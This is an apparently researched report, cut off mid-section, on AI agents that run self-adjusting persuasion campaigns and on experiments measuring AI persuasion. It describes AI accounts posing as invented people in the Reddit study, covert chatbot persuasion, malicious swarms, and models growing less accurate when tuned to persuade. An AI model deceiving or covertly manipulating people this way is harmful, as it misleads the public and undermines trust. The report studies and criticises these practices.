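# Autonomous AI agents that run persuasion campaigns and learn from the response

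## What a closed persuasion loop is

A closed persuasion loop is a campaign in which software writes messages, publishes them, measures how people respond and uses the measurements to write the next messages, with no person making decisions between rounds. Until recently, that work took a team of people. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do the writing, and developers have connected them to tools that could handle the rest. Advertisers, propaganda researchers and AI safety researchers use overlapping terms for parts of this process, so some definitions come first.

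A persuasion campaign is any organised series of messages meant to change beliefs or behaviour. The sender may be open about it, as charities and political parties usually are. An influence operation is an organised effort to shape what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. Its messages can be true or false, and the definition in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) also covers both. For example, a government that spreads accurate crime figures through made-up local residents is running an influence operation.

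An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory so that it can take many steps towards a goal. The tools might include a web browser or control of a computer, and users often state the goal in ordinary language (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Unlike a plain chatbot, which stops after it answers, an agent checks the result of each step and then takes another.

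In persuasion, a closed feedback loop is a cycle in which the measured response to earlier messages changes later ones without a person deciding the change. The term "closed loop" comes from engineering. A thermostat closes the loop by using the room's temperature to control the boiler, while a timer turns the boiler on at a set time regardless of the temperature.

### A campaign for a bus lane

Suppose a city is about to vote on a new bus lane. A residents' group in favour of it gives an agent a budget and two weeks to win support. (The group and all its figures are imaginary.) The agent works in five steps: write, deliver, observe, choose and revise.

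It first writes four short adverts, about journey times, ambulances, shop deliveries and children cycling to school. It then delivers each one, under the group's own name, to 5,000 residents it picks at random. Delivery matters because a published post can't change anyone's mind if no feed shows it to them. For this reason, *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of influence campaigns, logs a post's publication, its visibility and a person's actual encounter with it as separate events.

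Next the agent observes the response. The ambulance advert has drawn 150 clicks, or 3% of the people who received it. The other three have drawn about 100 each, or 2%. Clicks, likes, replies and shares are called engagement. The agent can also read the replies, in which several shopkeepers ask where their delivery vans will stop.

The agent now chooses the ambulance advert and drops the others. It has run an A/B test, an experiment that shows different messages to randomly chosen groups and compares the results. It could also have used a bandit algorithm, which shifts traffic towards better-performing messages while the test is still running. The agent then revises its message by writing four new adverts about ambulances, one of which also tells shopkeepers about the vans. These go out the same afternoon, and the cycle begins again.

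The group wanted votes, but the agent counted clicks, which are a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for the quantity that matters. The people who clicked may have been settled supporters, or opponents who wanted to leave an angry comment. Measuring the persuasive effect, meaning the change in belief or behaviour that a message causes, requires comparing residents who received the advert with a similar control group who did not. If 52% of the first group favour the lane and 51% of the control group do, the effect is one percentage point. The journey-time advert, with fewer clicks, might have had an effect of two points. In that case the loop worked as designed and still dropped its most persuasive message on the first day. In 2023, Goldstein and colleagues had already called clicks and shares "inadequate proxy measures of social influence".

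### Scripts, staff and agents

Many automated campaigns have no loop. A script that posts forty prepared messages about a bus lane, one each morning, will post the eleventh even if the first ten have angered residents. Using a language model to write the messages doesn't create a loop. In October 2019, a Harvard medical student responded to Idaho's public consultation on Medicaid, its health insurance for people on low incomes, with comments written by GPT-2, an early language model. Goldstein and colleagues report that volunteers could not tell them from comments written by people. But the consultation form gave the program no audience reaction to learn from.

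The best-known human-run case is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose staff posed as Americans online. *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, the U.S. Department of Justice's February 2018 indictment, alleged that the staff tracked audience size, likes, comments and reposts, and received reports on the performance of pages and individual posts. It also alleged that writers got feedback and directions to improve their posts. Adverts for one set of political rallies reached over 59,000 Facebook users in Florida, and more than 8,300 of them clicked, about one in seven. These figures measure engagement and don't show whether anybody voted differently.

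It is harder to say how closely the company's rewriting followed its measurements. Much of the feedback described in the indictment concerned whether posts looked authentically American. In September 2016, the person running one Facebook group was criticized in an internal review for publishing too few attacks on Hillary Clinton, a complaint about following orders that had little to do with audience response. The operation was also expensive. The company employed hundreds of people, including more than eighty on the American project by July 2016, and by that September its monthly budget had passed $1.25 million, which also paid for work aimed at Russia and other countries.

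In a closed loop the agent takes over both the reading of the figures and the rewriting.

| Step | Script | Human-run loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | A person, in advance | Staff | Agent |
| Deliver | Script, to a timetable | Staff, perhaps with scheduling software | Agent |
| Observe | Nobody has to | Staff read the figures | Agent |
| Choose | Fixed before the start | Staff or their managers | Agent |
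| Revise | Never | Staff | Agent |

People and agents can split the work. For example, an agent could write and deliver the messages while a campaign manager picks the most successful ones. Checking each step separately shows which ones a person handles.

### Which decisions stay with people

In the bus lane campaign, the residents' group still set the goal, the budget and the deadline, and it may also have decided which facts the agent could use and what would count as success. "No human in the loop" can therefore be true of only some decisions, so the phrase means little unless the speaker says which ones.

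Engineers have graded this sort of thing for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea machines. For AI agents it adopts the scheme of Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who name five levels after the part the user plays:

- As an operator, the bus-lane campaigner plans everything and asks the agent for a draft when she wants one.
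- As a collaborator, she divides the work with the agent and can take over its share at any time.
- As a consultant, she gives opinions and direction while the agent plans and carries out the campaign.
- As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for something consequential.
- As an observer, she can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch.

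The bus-lane loop is closed when she only observes. When she approves, it depends on what she approves. The loop is open if she must approve every revised advert, because a person's decision then comes between the audience's response and the revision. If she approves only spending above a certain sum, the agent can learn from its audience without her within that limit.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from what the agent can do. Other scales mix the two, such as one in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) that runs from a system that can do a single automated task to one that can do all tasks without oversight. The distinction matters when interpreting evidence. A test in which a model runs a campaign unaided shows that it can, but not how people will use it. And if investigators find a person approving posts in a real operation, the model may still have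 been able to run it without that approval.

Approval can also become a formality. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention, and they argue that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs none. The same reasoning applies to persuasion. A campaigner asked to approve two hundred revised adverts a day probably won't read them all, so it would help to know how often she rejects one.

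Proposals for official use can be vague about what people would have to approve. *Channeling Augustus*, Yayboke's commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, urges the United States to use agents in information operations abroad, mainly to work out whom to address and when. Yayboke, who is also chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, rules out domestic use and wants people to have "multiple points of control". People would validate the sources that agents find, but the commentary doesn't say whether someone would approve each message, or each change made after the audience responds.

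### Where the idea came from

The loop has two predecessors. The first is the covert campaign of the 2010s, which relied on simple bots and on troll farms, offices where paid staff ran false accounts. Bots were cheap but repetitive and poor at conversation, while people were more convincing but slow and expensive, as Olejnik and colleagues recount. The second is data-driven political advertising, in which campaigns test several versions of an email or advert on part of their audience and send the most effective one to the rest.

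Early papers on language models and propaganda focused mostly on the writing. Goldstein and colleagues, whose January 2023 paper followed an October 2021 workshop with 30 specialists, were mainly concerned that models would make propaganda cheaper, more fluent and harder to spot. They discussed feedback in two places. They noted that operators already tested material on one platform before spreading it to others, and they expected language models to let operators do more of this. They also raised the possibility that propagandists would train models on engagement data. They called the whole exercise speculative, and the paper is now best read as history because the systems they had in mind produced text on request and did not run campaigns.

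By January 2026 the warnings concerned agents. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, defines a malicious AI swarm as many AI-run accounts that work towards one campaign goal. The swarm keeps lasting identities and memory, coordinates while varying its tone and content, adapts in real time to engagement and human responses, needs minimal human oversight, and can work across platforms. Adaptation and minimal oversight together amount to a closed feedback loop. A single account can also run such a loop, as the bus-lane agent does under an honest name.

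The article is a policy argument by 22 researchers and reports no new experiment. It lists five technical advances that favour swarms. Only one is about learning from response; the others are coordination, the mapping of social networks, human-like mimicry and round-the-clock presence. The article says that swarms "may run millions of micro-A/B tests" if they have "sufficient signals". That condition matters because a million tests, each with two versions and a thousand viewers per version, would need two billion views. The article calls the harms conditional and says that platform design and business incentives will affect how far they occur. Bengio and colleagues list confirmed uses of AI in real influence operations, but this is weaker evidence than a demonstrated closed loop would be.

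### The same loop in ordinary advertising

A shoe shop runs a closed loop when it lets software shift its advertising budget towards whichever advert sells more shoes. This is lawful and common, and few customers would mind. Political uses can be benign too. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that AI tools might help people take part in civic life when they lack the time or language skills, provided the tools disclose that they are AI and don't impersonate anyone.

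If a car-park owner who opposes the bus lane used the same agent and had it speak through two hundred invented neighbours, the five steps would be the same. But residents could not allow for the owner's interest, because they wouldn't know the owner was involved. They would also count two hundred voices as two hundred separate opinions, and people often adjust their views to what they take their peers to think. Posing as one neighbour under a false name is an old trick, but running two hundred who can each remember past conversations and answer new ones would once have meant hiring many people. The worry therefore comes from covertness, deception and scale, and a feedback loop may make all of them more effective without being objectionable in itself.

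The American case against the Internet Research Agency was similar. The charges were conspiracy to defraud the United States, wire and bank fraud, and identity theft, and the alleged deceit included hiding foreign spending and failing to register as foreign agents. Measuring an audience was not part of the offence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies* states that prosecutors did not allege that the conduct altered the result of the 2016 election.

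### Three questions for the evidence

To show that agents can run the loop, an agent would have to complete all five steps several times on a real platform or a realistic copy of one, without a person stepping in to help.

A useful test of whether feedback improves persuasion compares two campaigns with the same agent, budget and audience, only one of which receives the response data. Many studies instead compare AI with human writers. That comparison can show uplift, which is how much more an actor achieves with AI than without it, but the gain might come entirely from cheap and fluent writing rather than from feedback.

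A persuasion loop can run as designed without changing opinions or votes across a population. The Internet Research Agency had staff, money and performance reports, yet 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its 2016 Twitter campaign, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues, who cite that result, add that the company also wanted to spread distrust, so the campaign may not have failed by the company's own standards. The residents' group could have an agent that never stalls and adverts that improve every day, and still lose the vote because only one resident in fifty saw the adverts.

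## How well AI-written messages and conversations persuade

A resident who sees a bus-lane advert may still vote as she had always intended. In the past few years, researchers have run large experiments to measure how much an AI system's arguments change people's opinions. In most of them, the AI's instructions stayed the same for every participant, so the results show how persuasive an agent would be before it had learned anything from its audience.

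### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to test whether a chatbot can persuade people to support the bus lane. They recruit 2,000 residents and ask each to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agree that the city should build it. They then randomly assign the residents to two groups. One group talks to a chatbot told to argue for the lane, and the control group talks to a chatbot about something unrelated, such as the weather. Afterwards, everyone answers the question again. If the first group now averages 58 and the control group 50, the persuasive effect is eight percentage points.

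Comparing the first group only with its own earlier answers would be less reliable. Residents may have become more supportive of the lane because of a traffic jam that morning, or because answering a question twice makes people think about it. The control group experienced the same traffic conditions and answered the same questions. Random assignment also makes the two groups alike on average, including in traits the researchers didn't measure.

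An effect of eight points is an average, so it doesn't show how many residents changed sides. A resident who moves from 20 to 28 still opposes the lane, and the same average could come from many small shifts or a few large ones. To find out whether the effect lasts, researchers ask the question again weeks or months later without repeating the conversation. They also check who has dropped out, because if residents who disliked the chatbot leave early, the ones who stay will make it look more persuasive than it was.

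### Reading a message or having a conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports the largest set of such experiments. Nearly 77,000 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

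Some participants instead read a 200-word message that a model had written. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41%) more than its written message did, and a conversation with the larger GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points (52%) more. These figures imply that the written messages moved people about seven points and the conversations about ten, so a short text could achieve roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, provided that people read it.

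In American experiments on controversial issues, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that interactive exchanges were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic message (*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*). Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that studies smaller than theirs had suggested the same. But a three-point difference is easy to miss without a very large sample, so their larger study probably deserves more weight, at least for British participants and the models of early 2025.

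### What made the models more persuasive

In the same experiments, the researchers varied the models and their instructions to see which changes affected persuasion. The models differed in size, measured by the amount of computation used in their initial training, and in post-training, the further training that shapes how a finished model behaves. The researchers also varied the persuasion strategy in the instructions and whether the model had information about the person it was talking to.

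| Change | Gain in persuasion | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more training computation | 1.6 points | Larger models were more accurate when post-training was the same |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of its August 2024 version | 3.5 points | Share of accurate claims fell by 12.5 points |
| A second model choosing among draft replies, for open-weight models | 2.3 points | Share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points |
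| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with simply being persuasive | 2.3 points | In the March 2025 GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate, against 78% with other instructions |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 points | No figure |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the gap between them comes from OpenAI's post-training. The gap was larger than the 3.2-point gain the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computation. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size had no reliable relationship with persuasion.

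The third row comes closest to a feedback loop. Using about 56,000 conversations in which they had measured opinion change, the researchers trained a second model, known as a reward model, to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. The chatbot then drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, from about six points to nine, level with that of the much larger August 2024 GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. People still collected the data and did the training between studies. Training a model to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no detectable gain.

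Facts and evidence persuaded people more than any other strategy the researchers tested. Some well-known techniques did worse than simply telling the AI to be persuasive, including moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The claims became less accurate as their number rose. Overall, fact-checking rated 81% of them as accurate. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive options would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who began by disagreeing. It would make about 22 claims per conversation instead of six, and about 30% of them would be inaccurate, up from 16%.

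Being false didn't seem to make claims more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The false claims seem more like a by-product of asking a model for so many claims. An agent that kept whatever persuaded people most could become less accurate in the same way, even if nobody asked it to lie.

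### Tailoring the argument to the person

Tailoring AI-written messages to each person has made them only slightly more persuasive in experiments, although many warnings about AI persuasion assume that the danger lies in giving every voter a different argument. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 personal data about each participant to tailor its messages. The messages persuaded people, but no more than untailored ones did. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for customised messages.

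The 2025 experiments had enough participants to detect a smaller effect, and they found one of 0.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods. The simplest gave the model the participant's starting opinion and their explanation of it. Others added details such as age, gender and party. No method in any of the studies gained more than one point.

These comparisons concern information the model had in advance. Every chatbot in the conversation experiments, tailored or not, could also read and answer what the participant wrote. The effect of giving a model someone's age and party affiliation is little evidence of whether an agent would gain more by remembering that person's reactions over months.

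### Conversations before real elections

Voters' views on abstract policy questions may be easier to shift than their choice between candidates they already know. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics.

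In the American study, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. According to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from AEI, a Washington think tank, that was about four times the average effect of adverts tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved a little over two points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. The shifts in Canada and Poland were larger.

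The researchers also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. Americans who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. This gap combines the opposing effects of the two chatbots. The pro-Harris conversations raised her support by 2.1 points compared with participants' earlier answers, and the pro-Trump conversations raised his by 1.4. In Canada, the equivalent increases were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre.

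Some of the effect in the American study was on turnout. Trump and Harris supporters who talked to a chatbot that supported their candidate rated themselves about 2.5 points more likely to vote, in both groups. The Canadian study found no such overall increase.

Instructing the pro-Poilievre chatbot to avoid facts and evidence reduced its effect on vote choice from 7.2 points to 2.5. The same instruction made no significant difference to vote choice for Carney or for either leading Polish candidate. Models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'", even when the models are instructed to be truthful.

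All these people had volunteered and knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The researchers also did not observe how anyone actually voted, a limit that an expert raised in comments to Science Media Centre Spain.

### Against debaters and canvassers

A ten-point shift is hard to interpret without knowing what a skilled person could achieve in the same conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people and AI models argue for the same British policies on the same chat platform. Participants weren't told which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who picked the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

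| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasiveness improved by only about one point, which was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual's estimated effect was reliably above the AI's average.

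The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI produced nearly 300 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims dropped from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Length and delay changed together, so it's unclear exactly how much the missing claims contributed. But the number of claims closely predicted persuasion for both people and AI.

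The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of claims that were false. If falsehoods don't bother people, an agent that learns only from their reactions won't learn to avoid them.

The researchers also tested whether the AI's lead extended to raising donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had worked for Save the Children for seven years, and gave participants a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI raised it by 21p. The AI had instructions to explain what small donations achieve, which was a different approach from the one it used to change opinions.

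The change of approach reflected earlier work on behaviour. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers had AI models talk to 14,779 UK adults about eight causes and then offered them the chance to act, for example by signing a real petition with their name and email address. The conversations had sizeable effects on what people did. But according to Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), that work also showed that a model's effect on attitudes can be unrelated to its effect on actions, and that conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to act. An agent that learned to improve its results on an opinion survey might therefore gain few signatures.

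### How long the change lasts

In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate persuasive effect remained after one month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect they measured remained after a similar interval. These results suggest that participants were doing more than politely agreeing with the chatbot.

In the longest follow-up, most of the effect had faded. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after their conversation, participants in the charity study received a new £1 to divide, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what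 they gave.

On these figures, a single conversation could matter shortly before a vote but would matter very little a year earlier. A campaign might compensate by contacting people repeatedly, but the follow-up studies tested only single encounters.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested repeated persuasion in an experiment that ran from June to the start of October 2026. The researchers built a working chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial assistants, and paid 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly changed the chatbot's instructions for some users, telling it to argue against the user's own view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody,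 whenever there was a natural opening. Other users kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end, as in a conventional survey experiment.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). One open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated one question as a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month. The covert arguments shifted that vote by one percentage point, which could easily have been chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

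The 21-point figure isn't directly comparable with those from the British studies because it counts people who switched sides on a yes-or-no question. On the original five-point agreement scale, the open conversation moved people by 0.49 points, or about 12 points when converted to a 100-point scale. That is close to the 12.9 points in the debater study. The covert effect is about one point on the same 100-point scale.

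Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on the home page. Exposure then nearly doubled, but 40% of the group still never saw basic income mentioned. In this persuasion loop, it was the researchers who noticed that the message wasn't reaching users and revised the campaign.

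However, lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. When Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on users who had received the covert argument, it doubled to 0.068 standard deviations but was still far below 0.36. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more arguments but were no more persuaded. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences naming basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat.

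The comparison was somewhat unfair to covert persuasion because people answered the survey straight after the open conversation, while some had last heard a covert argument weeks before. Among users who had an opening for the topic in the final 24 hours, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. The researchers chose this 24-hour comparison after seeing the data and caution against treating it as causal, although the result is consistent with the way effects faded in the other studies.

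Users in the covert group were slightly more likely than those in the control group to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Arguing more often or more forcefully might have had a larger effect, but it would also have been more obvious. A company with more time could train a model for subtle persuasion instead of just changing its instructions, and this experiment doesn't rule out that training would work better. However, the researchers chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect even smaller effects in a heated election.

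### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who, unlike the participants in that study, did not know they were being studied. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to the writer of a reply that changes their view.

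The researchers' unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the AI. One saw only the post. Another also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by a language model from their posting history. The researchers trained the third on past comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies and another language model picked the best. A researcher reviewed that reply before it went out.

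Posters gave deltas to 17% of the generic replies and 18% of the personalised ones, compared with about 3% of comments by ordinary users. Tailoring again added almost nothing. Replies from the model trained on successful comments earned deltas 9% of the time, about half as often as the generic ones. That model differed from the others in several ways, so the result doesn't show that learning from an audience makes replies less persuasive.

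These rates are weaker evidence of persuasion than they look. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted, which left 478. This would bias the rates if people were more likely to delete a post after a certain kind of discussion. The Decoder counted 137 deltas for 1,783 comments over the whole period, or about 8%, but that total covers more than the sample in the draft. The 3% came from users who chose to comment, not from a randomly assigned control group. A delta is also a public courtesy on a forum devoted to changing minds, and nobody checked whether the posters still held their new opinions a month later.

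The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that some of the AI accounts had posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. They said they had checked each comment for harm, which means a person had approved the comments posted as a rape survivor.

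Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Samia Hurst, a bioethicist on Switzerland's national advisory commission, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that research participants are providing a service and must be told about the risks, even low ones. Others objected that the study had damaged the forum, because members now had reason to wonder whether they were arguing with a machine.

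The university's ethics committee saw the plans in advance. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The lead researcher received a formal warning. The university at first told the moderators that the findings were too valuable, and the risks too small, to justify suppressing publication. After Reddit announced legal demands, the researchers decided not to publish. The draft remains the only detailed account of the results, and no journal has reviewed it.

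### From a paid conversation to a feed

Someone scrolling a feed, unlike almost everyone in these studies, hasn't agreed to spend nine minutes on a political question or asked strangers to change her mind. A message can affect her only if she receives it and then accepts it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) examines both steps together when comparing chatbots with ordinary campaigning. Survey experiments guarantee that participants receive the message. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion has used this kind of "enforced exposure".

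*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which leading AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. This is good evidence of how persuasive the models are once people are paying attention. But an advert can reach people who would never start a political conversation, and the models' advantage per conversation may not make up for the difference in reach. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note that exposure to online content varies far more than its persuasiveness does, so how many people a campaign reaches may matter more than how persuasive its messages are.

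The short posts of a social media feed also remove the AI's advantage over the debaters, which depended on answering immediately with hundreds of words and dozens of claims. At about fifty words a message, roughly the length of a post, the AI did no better than a well-coached person, though it could still write many more posts for very little money.

The covert chatbot study is closer to everyday life, though its results don't apply directly to feeds either. An assistant has to wait for its user to mention money or work before it can slip in a remark about basic income. An account on a social network can post about its topic all day, though everyone may ignore it. It can also reply to people and draw a few of them into the long exchanges that persuade best. The Reddit experiment showed that AI accounts can hold such exchanges with people who don't know they are talking to an AI, but it took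 place on a forum where everyone had come to argue.

The seven-point effect of a written message probably overstates what one post could do, since participants were given 200 words and had a reason to read to the end. The roughly one-point effect of campaign adverts may be a better guide, but adverts come from a known sender, and none of these experiments tested the effect of dozens of accounts that seem to be independent neighbours.

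Researchers in these studies also knew which messages had worked, because participants rated their views on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after. An agent posting to a social media feed wouldn't have those ratings to learn from.

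## What an agent can observe about its audience

On a social media feed, the figures a campaign gets first are usually the ones least connected to what people believe. The bus-lane agent can count views within minutes, but measuring persuasive effect requires a survey with a control group, which takes days and costs money. The table roughly compares the signals the agent could use.

| Signal | Speed | Cost | Main sources of noise | Distance from belief change |
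|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views | Minutes | None | Bots, people scrolling past | Very far |
| Clicks | Minutes to hours | None | Curiosity, accidents, small numbers | Far |
| Likes | Minutes to hours | None | Existing supporters, earlier likes | Far |
| Replies | Minutes to days | Low, since a model can read them | Anger, a talkative minority | Varies, as some give reasons |
| Shares | Hours to days | None | Existing supporters, the sharer's own audience | Far |
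| Donations | Hours to weeks | Low | Income, existing supporters, small numbers | Close to behaviour, less so to belief |
| Survey answers | Days | High | Politeness, who agrees to answer | Close, if there is a control group |
| Conversation | Minutes | Moderate | Politeness, poor self-knowledge, who agrees to talk | Fairly close |

Small numbers of clicks are a bigger problem than the bus-lane example suggested, where 3% of residents clicked on the ambulance advert. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (Donati and Song, 2026) reports a Facebook experiment whose figures imply that only about 0.23% of users clicked through from a post about racial justice. At that rate, an advert shown to 5,000 residents would get eleven or twelve clicks, and a lead of three or four over another advert could easily be chance.

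### What likes and shares measure

People tend to share political news that suits their own side, particularly when they expect their followers to approve. Marie and Petersen (2025), in *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, matched survey answers from 1,308 American Twitter users with the links they had posted. About 77% had shared nothing from the political news sites on the researchers' list. Users who thought their followers were more like-minded, by one standard deviation, shared about 47% more real news from sites on their own side. In two experiments, a like-minded audience made people more willing to share headlines that favoured their party.

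A resident who shares the bus-lane advert may therefore be a cyclist who already supported the lane and whose friends are mostly cyclists. If the agent kept whichever advert people shared most, it could become very good at pleasing cyclists without persuading any drivers.

Likes also attract more likes. The Hong Kong university HKUST (2025) describes an experiment on the Chinese app WeChat that covered 82 adverts and more than 5.5 million showings. Adverts with one visible like had like and click rates nearly one percentage point higher than adverts with none. Displaying further likes led more people to add their own but didn't increase clicks. An advert's popularity can therefore partly reflect an early lead and be a poor measure of its argument's strength.

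Bots distort the figures further. *Influencing Belief in LLM-Based Agent Networks*, a master's thesis (Burmester, 2026), cites a report by the security company Imperva that automated traffic online now exceeds human traffic. That statistic doesn't measure the share of likes that comes from bots, but an agent that receives only the total number of likes can't subtract the bots' likes. If agents from two rival campaigns argued under a post, each would record the other's replies as engagement.

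### When hostile comments raise engagement

Donati and Song's experiment is the clearest case of engagement and persuasion moving in opposite directions. They worked with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, and first advertised its posts to about 135,000 Facebook users to collect genuine comments. People in conservative areas clicked fewer reactions such as "like" or "angry" than people in progressive areas but commented more often, and their comments were overwhelmingly negative.

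The researchers then showed some of the same posts to about a million new users. Each post appeared with no comments, two supportive ones, two hostile ones or one of each, chosen at random. Compared with no comments, hostile comments increased reactions, comments and shares by about 43% and clicks to the organisation's website by 15%. Supportive comments had little effect.

In a separate survey experiment with the same posts and comments, the hostile comments moved people's attitudes away from the organisation's position and reduced donations to it by 7.2%. An agent with only the Facebook figures would have concluded that the hostile comments were helping. The two experiments involved different people, so they don't show that those who clicked became less supportive. Still, both assigned the comments at random, so they are much better evidence than a comparison of popular and unpopular posts.

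For some campaigns, a click is the goal. Barrett and McGregor (2025) point out in *No Better Than Soup?* that political campaigns use many of their Facebook adverts to collect email addresses or raise money. An agent that counts sign-ups is measuring such a campaign's actual goal.

### The feed chooses who responds

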